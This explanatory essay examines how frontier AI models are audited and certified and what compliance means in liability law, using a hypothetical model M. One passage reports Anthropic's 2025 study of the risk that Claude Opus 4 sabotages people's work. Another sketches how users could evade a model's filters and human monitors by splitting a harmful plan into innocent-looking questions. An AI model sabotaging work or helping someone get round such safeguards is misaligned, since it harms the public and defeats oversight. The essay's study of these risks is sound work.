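Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the controls and audits should give people more confidence that each company's technology will work as intended. They should give some, but concluding from a favourable audit that the technology is safe also assumes that the controls were the right ones, and the Accord doesn't clearly call for anyone outside the company to check that.

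### Asking whether the framework is good enough

According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the draft Great American AI Act, a broad federal proposal, would require each large developer to hire a government-licensed "independent verification organization". This organisation would verify that the developer followed its framework and also assess whether the framework mitigated catastrophic risk to an acceptable level.

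In July 2026 a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives introduced a separate bill drawn from the draft, as Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) identifies it as H.R. 9925, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), assigns compliance auditing and adequacy review to different reviewers. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate.

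| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The six signatories |
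| What the reviewer has to find out | Whether the developer met the Act's requirements and followed its framework | Whether the developer followed its framework | Whether the framework and safeguards are good enough | Whether controls operate as intended |
| Who can do it | A competent third party | A competent third party | A federally licensed organisation | An independent auditor or evaluator |
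| Status | Law, with audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill | Voluntary |

A reviewer needs a criterion to decide whether safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Catastrophic risk covers incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in certain ways, such as through an unsupervised cyberattack.

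Suppose the assessor expects M to bring $50 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $10 billion, so M passes. If the chance were 10%, the expected cost would be $100 billion and M would fail. But the bill doesn't require this calculation, and a cautious assessor might give a catastrophe more weight than its expected cost.

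Under this criterion, M could also pass with a 10% chance of catastrophe if its benefits rose to $200 billion, which many people would reject. People living near a water plant, for example, may not accept that risk just so that somebody else's business can be more profitable. The bill leaves the assessor to decide how to count such people and how to compare deaths with money.

A licensed organisation would report to the developer and the Commerce Department at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended corrections, and the organisation would then have seven days to say whether it considers the response adequate. If the organisation later learned that M had new abilities that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to issue a supplementary report. A conclusion about adequacy can become outdated much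 faster than a finding that the developer followed its framework last year.

The bill doesn't make it an offence to reject the organisation's advice, although regulations could make some corrections mandatory. The developer would have to include the unfavourable opinion in its report to the government, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary, rather than the organisation, could suspend M's development or use.

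The bill doesn't completely separate auditing compliance from judging adequacy. The developer's report must also include the licensed organisation's determination on whether the developer followed its framework. This is sensible because an assessor who judged only the written rules could endorse strict safeguards that the developer wasn't using.

### Agreeing with a conclusion and doubting the argument

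Some outside review of this kind already happens without a law requiring it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a review of the report, and Anthropic published both that October.

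METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion about the level of risk, but it doubted some of the arguments and evidence and suggested improvements. A simple pass would have hidden this disagreement, which matters because fewer of Anthropic's reasons might hold for the next model. If Anthropic relied on a weak argument again, it might wrongly reach the same conclusion.

The review also came months after Anthropic released the model in May, so it couldn't have influenced the launch. Anthropic chose to write the report and invite METR, and a developer with a worse model or a worse argument could have chosen not to ask for a review.

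In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that evaluators publish their disagreements with a developer's conclusions about risk. An evaluator could do this without deciding exactly how much risk is acceptable. For example, she could write that M's developer had underestimated how often saboteurs would get past its filters, and leave the public and officials to decide whether the higher figure was tolerable. This would be less than a full adequacy review, but it would avoid having a private company decide how much danger everyone else should live with.

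### A safety case for M

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release, and presents safety cases as one way to do so. The paper takes "safe enough" to mean that the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the main claim of a safety case includes a value judgement. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace safety cases to safety-critical industries and stress that the arguments must be defensible.

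A safety case has a main claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Suppose M's developer wants to claim that, with respect to attacks on water supplies, M is acceptably safe to offer to the public as a chat assistant for the next year. The developer could divide this claim into smaller ones and give evidence for each.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might doubt |
|---|---|---|
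| About 20 people a year will seriously try to use M for an attack | Police records and misuse of earlier models | A more capable model may attract more of them |
| M's filters stop 80% of them | A month of attacks by skilled testers, including split-up questions | Saboteurs may find a trick that the testers missed |
| Staff who monitor accounts stop 75% of the rest | Drills with fake accounts | The staff may have expected a drill |
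| M's help raises a saboteur's chance of success by two percentage points | Trials on a simulated plant, with and without M | Real plants may be easier to attack |

The argument is mostly multiplication. The filters let four of the 20 saboteurs through and the staff stop three of those, so one person a year gets M's help. That adds 0.02 successful attacks a year, or one every 50 years. The developer then argues that this is acceptable, given how useful M is to everybody else.

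A good reviewer would closely examine the step from four people to one. The staff caught 75% of the fake accounts in the drills, but the people who get past the filters are not a random selection of saboteurs. They may get past by spreading their plan over a dozen innocent-looking questions, which could also make their conversations look innocent to the staff. If the staff caught none of them, all four would get help, and M would add one successful attack about every 12 years. The developer could have reported every test honestly and still have underestimated the risk by a factor of four by assuming that the catch rate in the drills applies to these people.

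S's 1% ceiling applied to every model. The reviewer of a safety case has no such ceiling unless somebody gives her one, so she has to judge whether one attack in 50 years is acceptable for this model in this use. If the developer later lets M control the pumps at a water plant, she'll need a new argument and may reach a different answer.

This makes it much harder for a model to pass by exploiting a gap in the standard. The split-up questions count against M even if no committee thought of them. But it makes the result less predictable, as with any standard that asks only for "appropriate" safeguards.

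A regulator can reduce the disagreement by setting the acceptable level of risk itself. Britain's Health and Safety Executive published guidance in 2001 that treats a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 as the most a member of the public should have to tolerate from a workplace. An operator then has to show that its site stays below the limit, and usually that it has taken every reasonably practicable step to reduce the risk further. There is no agreed figure for frontier models, and it would be hard to show that a model stayed below one.

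The legal meaning of a safety case also depends on how legislators word the requirement. If a law only requires M's developer to produce a safety case, the developer can comply with a bad one. If the case must show that M is acceptably safe, the assessor also has to judge M's risk.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had just refuelled in mid-air caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The British lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, which reported in October 2009 that fuel had most probably overflowed and reached a very hot air duct, a danger created by old changes to the aircraft's design.

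BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

The Nimrod had flown for more than 30 years, so almost everybody involved assumed from the start that it was safe and treated the work as documenting a fact they already knew. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", meaning nobody had finished assessing them, and it didn't make this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ supported the work without having read BAE's reports.

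An auditor with a checklist could have confirmed that the manufacturer had written a safety case for the Nimrod and that an independent adviser had supported it. Those checks would not have revealed that a hot duct ran close to where fuel could collect. The case failed because nobody tried hard enough to prove it wrong, and a developer that has already scheduled M's launch may also be tempted not to look hard for flaws in its safety case.

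Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and easier to understand, with more input from the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for dangers instead of reassurance. For M, this would mean giving the last column of the table above at least as much attention as the evidence column. A reviewer with enough time to find doubts of her own would also help. OpenAI itself decides whether the protections in its safety cases are sufficient, so an outsider in QinetiQ's position could at most advise it.

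### How sure an auditor can be

An auditor who spends two weeks reading documents may reach the same conclusion about M's developer as one who spends six months inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers can tell such audits apart. Higher levels give the auditor more confidence in her conclusion.

At the lowest level, limited assurance, an audit usually takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model much as a customer would, and receives a small amount of confidential information about the system and the company's decisions. Even a few weeks is much longer than the four business days SecureBio had to test OpenAI's Astra.

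Moderate assurance takes at least months and extends to the company's practices. The auditor gets partial access to the inner workings of the company's key systems and can test what a model can do with all its safeguards removed. She also sees unredacted safety cases, records of past incidents, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company divided its computing power. She might learn from the computing records, for example, that the company had trained a model its safety team never mentioned. She also interviews staff in several departments, and some of the monitoring is continuous. The highest level would involve continuous checks meant to work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

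These levels measure the quality of the evidence, not of the model or its rules. An auditor could conclude with moderate assurance that M's developer strictly follows its framework and tolerates 94 successful attacks out of 100. Another could conclude, with only limited assurance, that a different developer's framework is excellent. A reader needs to know both what question the auditor asked and how sure she is of the answer.

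SB 315 doesn't specify a level of access. It entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for her work, but the developer may make her read them on its premises and forbid her to take notes. A developer might argue that a running model isn't a material, and that the auditor can check compliance from documents. The FRONTIER Act would explicitly include personnel and systems in the compliance auditor's access. The organisation assessing adequacy would also have to report any material limits on its access, which would at least warn readers that its assessment may be incomplete.

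Developers have some good reasons to restrict access. An auditor who could copy M's weights, the numbers that make up the model, would create a new way for M to leak, and a full list of its weaknesses would help a saboteur. But the same restrictions can hide problems. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP's implant factory eight times without examining an implant, and an auditor who never tests M could miss problems in much the same way.

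### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois, M's developer will choose and pay its own auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor who wants to keep a large client has a reason to be lenient.

Critics often compare this with credit ratings. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks that created mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official US inquiry reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 later lost it. The agencies were judging how risky the securities were, not checking whether the banks had followed their own rules, so the comparison is even more worrying for adequacy reviews than for compliance audits. Anyone who checks the dates can show that an auditor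 ignored a missed deadline, but a reviewer who is a little too optimistic about M can usually defend her opinion.

More competition between auditors might not help. A 2011 study by the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third rating agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings of companies became more generous and less useful for predicting defaults. If several organisations could assess M, its developer might similarly look for the one willing to accept the most risk.

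Changing how auditors are assigned, paid and checked can make their reports more accurate, though. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested this with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the real ones were above it. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the plants they audited polluted less.

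The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much each one contributed. Also, nobody can measure whether M's risk is acceptable in the way that someone can remeasure a chimney's smoke the next day. Still, the experiment is good evidence that conflicts of interest depend on how the system is designed, and that even auditors used to pleasing their clients can do honest work.

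Advocates of licensed auditors argue that a licence can create similar incentives. An early version of this case appeared in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), by Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. They proposed that governments decide which outcomes they want and license private firms to regulate developers to achieve them. Developers would have to buy regulation from one of these firms. Clark and Hadfield thought private firms could attract expertise and adapt to new technology more easily than a government agency, as long as the government kept checking the results and could withdraw a licence.

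The FRONTIER Act would use much of this approach. To get a licence, an assessor would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. It would lose the licence if it stopped being independent, if technology made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In that last case, it could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer didn't make. Assessors would have a strong reason to report problems, because an assessor that kept quiet could lose its whole business, not just one client.

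It is hard to tell when an assessor has been too lenient. Borrowers default often enough for people to compare credit ratings with results, but M might have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and run for decades without one. Officials would therefore need to find weak assessments before anything went wrong. The bill would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, like the repeated measurements in Gujarat. Whether this worked would depend on how often officials used this power and whether they could find another assessor with the necessary skill.

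There may not be many qualified independent assessors. The people who understand frontier models best often work for the companies that make them, have done so recently or hope to. The bill allows for this shortage by delaying the duty to obtain an adequacy assessment until a year after the government has licensed an organisation able to do one. Congress's auditors would report every year on the number of licensed organisations and their independence. The bill would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the job without that protection, but it also means that an assessor that was merely careless would risk little beyond losing its licence.

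California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed a lighter form of control. AI auditors would enrol in a public state register, and people could report misconduct by registered auditors. A register helps customers identify an auditor and makes it harder for a dishonest one to start again unnoticed. But enrolment, unlike accreditation, isn't meant to test competence, so it would provide little evidence that an auditor could judge M.

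Some reviewers avoid the conflict of interest that fees create by not charging any. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still depends on those companies for access. Without a legal right to see the evidence, a nonprofit that published too many unwelcome conclusions might not be invited to review the next report.

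## What compliance proves in court

Suppose B has certified that M meets S, and a saboteur then gets M's help through the dozen innocent-looking questions. He contaminates a city's water, and a resident who falls ill sues M's developer, which shows the court B's certificate. For many other products, courts and legislatures have had to decide how much such a certificate should count. California's legislature changed its answer for AI several times between March 2025 and September 2026.

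### Three possible effects

With a conclusive defence, the developer would win as soon as it proved the fact that the law protects, even if the resident could show that a careful company would have caught the split-up questions. The judge would have no reason to hear evidence about whether S was good enough, because the legislature would already have decided that it was. If the law protects every model that B has certified, it covers the M that B tested only in English, but if it protects models that fulfil S, the resident can still win by proving that B was wrong about M.

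Under a rebuttable presumption, the court would start by assuming that the developer took reasonable care, and the resident would have to bring evidence that it didn't. An expert could testify that S overlooks split-up questions and that other developers test for them.

The certificate could also be just one piece of evidence, which jurors would weigh along with the developer's emails and the saboteur's conversations with M. A month of attacks by skilled testers would probably impress them more than a few hundred requests in English.

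If compliance raises a presumption or counts as ordinary evidence, the resident can accept that M complied with S and still argue that a careful developer wouldn't have relied on S. This argument makes sense only if a model can comply with an inadequate standard, as the fulfilment view allows.

### Tugs without radios

In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them took shelter, but neither of these tugs had a working receiver. Their owner argued that tug companies didn't generally supply radios.

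The federal appeals court ruled against the owner in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand noted that a receiver was cheap and reliable. He accepted that reasonable care is usually the same as common practice, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what care requires. He didn't strictly need this principle to decide the case, because he also found no settled custom about radios, which some tugs carried and others did not. But American courts have generally followed it, with medical malpractice as the main exception.

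Even if every developer tested its models only with single messages, a jury could find M's developer careless for doing the same if the danger of longer conversations was known and testing for it was cheap. Courts usually treat a voluntary standard such as S much as they treat common industry practice, as evidence of what people in the industry consider careful.

Requirements in statutes and regulations carry more weight, though mostly against a company that breaks them. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarised the rule in section 4 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). If a product breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation, it is defective with respect to the risks that the requirement was meant to reduce. If the product complies, the court should take that into account but may still find it defective. The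 difference makes sense if these requirements are minimums, since falling below a minimum is usually wrong but meeting it may not be enough.

Under the Institute's commentary, compliance can sometimes settle a case. A court may find that a product isn't defective if the rule is recent, deals with the exact issue in dispute, and came from a thorough, expert process. Compliance deserves little or no weight if a company gave the agency false information or withheld something important, as Boeing did when it withheld its test pilot's slow response to MCAS. These conditions are mostly about whether the rule was adequate, so a judge applying them has to assess the rule as well as the product.

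A restatement isn't binding until a court adopts it. Section 4 is also about products, and American courts are still working out whether software is one. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app go ahead, but not claims about the ideas its chatbot expressed. M's developer might therefore argue that section 4 doesn't apply to M's answers.

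### Twenty hours and 1,200 hours

The US Supreme Court has decided two cases about medical devices that federal regulators had allowed onto the market after very different reviews. Both depended on a 1976 statute that bars states from imposing requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. Lawyers use the term pre-emption when federal law overrides state law in this way. If pre-emption applies to an injured patient's claim, it works like a conclusive defence.

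Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared the part she blamed, a wire called a lead, because it was substantially equivalent to devices on the market before the 1976 law. The agency had told the manufacturer, Medtronic, not to treat this as an endorsement of the lead's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let her claims go ahead. All nine justices agreed that she could challenge the design, since the FDA had compared the lead with older ones and had not required any particular design. They split five to four over her claims about manufacturing and warnings.

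Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst in his artery. His doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure limit on the label. The FDA had given the catheter premarket approval, which requires reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective and involves weighing its probable benefits against its risks. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the federal medical device statute blocked his claims about the catheter's design, its label and how Medtronic made it.

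The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each application for premarket approval, compared with 20 hours for a review of equivalence. These figures were already old, from a 1987 congressional hearing. Most devices took the quicker route. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices as equivalent and gave premarket approval to 32.

Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the Court's opinion, also gave a practical reason for blocking such claims. He argued that jurors see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped, so they may demand a design that is safer for one person and worse for everyone else. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, answered that Congress had passed the 1976 law to protect patients after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women. She found it hard to believe that Congress had taken away patients' right to sue without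 saying so clearly.

Even under *Riegel*, a patient may sue under state law if the device didn't meet the federal requirements. If Medtronic had won approval for one catheter and sold a different one, the approval would not have protected the company. By the same reasoning, approval would not protect PIP from lawsuits over its implants with the wrong gel.

### The length of the review or the wording of the law

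Two later cases about medicines show that a more thorough review does not always give a company more protection.

Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug. The FDA had fully reviewed the drug and approved its label, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Court let her keep the damages a jury had awarded for inadequate warnings. The 1976 clause covers devices, and Congress had written nothing similar for prescription drugs. Gladys Mensing developed a movement disorder after taking a generic drug, which the FDA had approved because it was equivalent to an older drug. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court blocked her claim about the warning because federal law required the generic to carry the same label as the older drug, and its maker couldn't strengthen that label on its own.

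| Case | Official review | Could the patient's claim go ahead? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lohr* | Equivalence to an older device | Yes | The FDA had not required a particular design |
| *Riegel* | Full review of safety and effectiveness | No | The approval imposed requirements on that device |
| *Levine* | Full review of safety and effectiveness | Yes | No clause overrode state claims about drugs |
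| *Mensing* | Equivalence to an older drug | No | The maker could not lawfully change the label |

The Court seems to have looked first at what Congress had written and what federal law required of the company. If the depth of the review had decided these cases, Levine would have lost and Mensing would have won. The review mattered in *Riegel* because the statute protected companies from additional state "requirements", and premarket approval fixed the details of a particular device. The FDA could have spent 1,200 hours reviewing Lohr's pacemaker without imposing any such requirements.

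How an AI law is drafted could therefore matter more for M than the effort put into assessing it. Suppose Congress copied the 1976 clause into a law on frontier models. The developer could rely on *Riegel* if an agency approved M's exact safeguards after weighing its risks and benefits, but the resident could rely on *Lohr* if the agency found only that M was no more dangerous than an older model. The EU's Code of Practice also compares models this way, exempting those at least as safe as a "safe reference model" from certain duties.

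### California's first proposal

Under the March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813*, the state's attorney general would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, its certification would be an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant who proved it would defeat the claim, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

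According to the bill's legislative findings, a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and promote care, because companies would have to follow good practices to get certified. A group of academics and other AI experts supported the bill because traditional agencies struggle to keep up with the technology. Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

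The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the hearing in April, described the defence as "near total immunity". In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The family could not sue the company or the developer if neither had meant to cause harm. The certifier could lose its designation but would face no other penalty under the bill. The analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards, and that a developer with a certificate would have little reason to look for new dangers.

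A coalition of technology-policy and children's groups pointed out that the defence would still work after a certifier had started to withdraw a certificate, because it depended only on whether the model was certified when the injury happened. This puts the recognition view into law, so a developer could know that its model no longer met the certifier's rules and still be protected until the certifier finished withdrawing the certificate.

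I think the best argument against the defence came from the Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people in such lawsuits. They argued that a company that followed good standards could already tell a court that doing so was reasonable, so the defence would change the result mainly for companies that had followed bad standards or been careless in some way the standards didn't cover. Supporters could reply that a court's judgement is hard to predict, and that developers might not pay for a voluntary certificate without more certainty. But that certainty would leave the sick resident to bear the losses from any gap in S.

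Business groups had different objections. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" and "acceptable mitigation of risk" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to use established bodies such as ISO.

### The presumption of reasonable care

McNerney agreed to weaken the defence. In the text of 1 May 2025, certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care. The presumption applied only in claims against developers, so it would no longer have protected the company that put the dangerous cars on the road. The amendments also clarified that certifiers would certify models and applications, whereas the March text had required them to certify developers' care.

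It is unclear how much the presumption would have helped M's developer. The resident could overcome it with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Some California presumptions move the burden of proof to the other side, while others disappear once that side produces enough evidence. This wording sounds more like the second kind. But the resident would need evidence against the developer even without the presumption, because a person who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless. The presumption might have mattered more in practice, by encouraging people with weaker evidence to settle or give up.

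The Senate Committee on Appropriations' cost analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), warned that designating certifiers could create significant extra work for the state's Department of Justice. The committee held the bill that May, and it did not move again until January 2026.

### Two tiers of standards

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the January amendments deleted the presumption. A new state commission would now designate the assessors, renamed independent verification organizations (IVOs). Each applicant would have to submit a plan that proposed its own definition of acceptable risk, with measurable targets. The commission could reject the application but not change the plan.

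The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) quotes Fathom, which supported this version and compared IVOs with the private bodies that write accounting rules and certify environmentally friendly buildings. TechNet complained that the bill now lacked clear incentives. The complaint was reasonable, because a developer would pay for verification without any promised advantage in court. The Senate passed the bill on 27 January by 31 votes to 7.

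In June, McNerney changed the plan again, so that the commission itself would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance" standard would set out how to determine whether a model met the safety, reliability and security requirements of state law. An "advanced safety" standard would identify models that substantially exceeded those requirements, followed emerging best practices and achieved demonstrable results. Ordinary auditors could check models against the first kind, and IVOs would specialise in the second.

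The two tiers separated compliance from adequacy less neatly than their names suggest. An IVO that found M met an advanced standard would still be reporting that M fulfilled requirements the commission had decided on. The June text required only the advanced standards to include criteria for whether a model's risk was appropriate, given its purpose, its likely misuse and the people it could affect. Later amendments extended this requirement to both tiers.

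The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), prepared for a hearing on 1 July, records the arguments over the tiers. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, liked that the commission could update its standards without new legislation and that a developer who exceeded the minimum would have a credible way to show it. TechNet feared that California's idea of best practice would conflict with that of other states, such as Ohio and Connecticut. The Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be only advice or become regulatory benchmarks in practice.

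The committee's amendments answered part of that question. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system had been audited under one of the standards would be "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

| Version of SB 813 | Who would designate the assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
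| May 2025 | Attorney general | Certification creates a presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | A new commission | None specified |
| July 2026 | A state agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| September 2026, as enacted | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

### The law California enacted

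In August 2026 the legislature removed the commission and the two tiers. It kept the sentence about audits but reworded it slightly. The Assembly passed the final text by 67 votes to 6, the Senate agreed by 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

The law affects the resident's case much as *The T.J. Hooper* and the Restatement would anyway. M's developer can't end the case by producing an audit, but the resident will find it harder to keep one from the jury. The sentence covers the fact that somebody performed an audit, whether or not the result was favourable. If an auditor warned the developer about split-up questions a year before the attack, the resident would want the jury to read the report.

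The August changes also made it less clear which standards count. The audit must follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but the state no longer has to write any standards for models. It only has to identify and consider existing ones when it decides who may become an IVO, so a court may have to work out which of them qualify. The changes also redefined a "covered AI audit", from an audit of whether a model meets minimum safety requirements to an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. As in Illinois, the auditor might never test the model.

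California's new law treats a breach differently from the Restatement. It doesn't make anyone liable just for failing to meet a standard identified under it, although the failure might still count as evidence of carelessness. The law also doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO or undergo an audit.

### How California will designate IVOs

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the application requirements and the criteria for designation. It must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

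An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency has to consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of a model in operation, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and stays independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies a reasonable market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result.

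The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and it must consider grounds including misleading statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The March 2025 bill would have let the attorney general revoke a designation if a certified model caused significant harm, but the enacted list has no such ground. An IVO could still lose its designation for assessing M carelessly. Each designated IVO must report every year on its methods and on any change in funding that affects its independence.

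Designation resembles accreditation, since the agency judges the assessor and not the model. The legislature evidently expected people to mistake approval of the assessor for approval of the model. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing its criteria is not a recommendation or endorsement of any AI system or model, and the law also provides that nothing in it amounts to an endorsement by the state. The FDA gave Medtronic much the same warning about Lohr's pacemaker lead.

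The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the law as a voluntary, flexible framework that takes effect on 1 January. A developer that advertised M as "California-approved" because an IVO had assessed it would be making a claim the law specifically denies.

### European claims after 9 December 2026

If the attack happened in Europe, the resident might not have to prove negligence, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. This is the rule under both the EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive, which still covers earlier products.

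The new directive explicitly covers software, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. It excludes free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. People can claim for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. The water company couldn't claim for its pumps under the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes property used solely for work.

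M's developer might argue that the damage came from information, which isn't a product under the directive. The Court of Justice accepted a similar argument in *Krone* (2021), under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The Court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The resident could reply that her complaint is about the software, which should have recognised the plan and refused to help. It is hard to predict which argument would win.

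Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including the relevant safety requirements, foreseeable use, and any recall or other official intervention over safety. M's compliance with a standard would therefore be one piece of evidence among others, even if the standard gave M a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

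Breaking a rule has a stronger effect than complying with one. If the resident shows that M breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that M was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The Code of Practice is voluntary, so breaching it alone wouldn't have this effect. A breach of the AI Act might, but the developer could dispute whether the Act's duties on systemic risk are product safety requirements of the kind Article 10 covers.

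Under Article 11, compliance is a complete defence only if complying with legal requirements made the product defective. If a statute forced M's developer to use a particular filter, and that filter caused the harm, the developer could escape liability. But neither the AI Act nor the Code forbids a developer to protect M against split-up questions, so the developer couldn't use this defence if M lacked that protection.

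The directive also accounts for the control that software companies keep after a sale. M's developer can't escape liability by showing that M was safe at release if a later update made it defective, or if the developer failed to supply an update needed to keep it safe. The developer can argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while M was under its control, unless the country concerned has excluded that defence. A developer that learned about the split-up questions in March and left M unchanged until an attack in June couldn't use this defence, even if S still counted only single messages.
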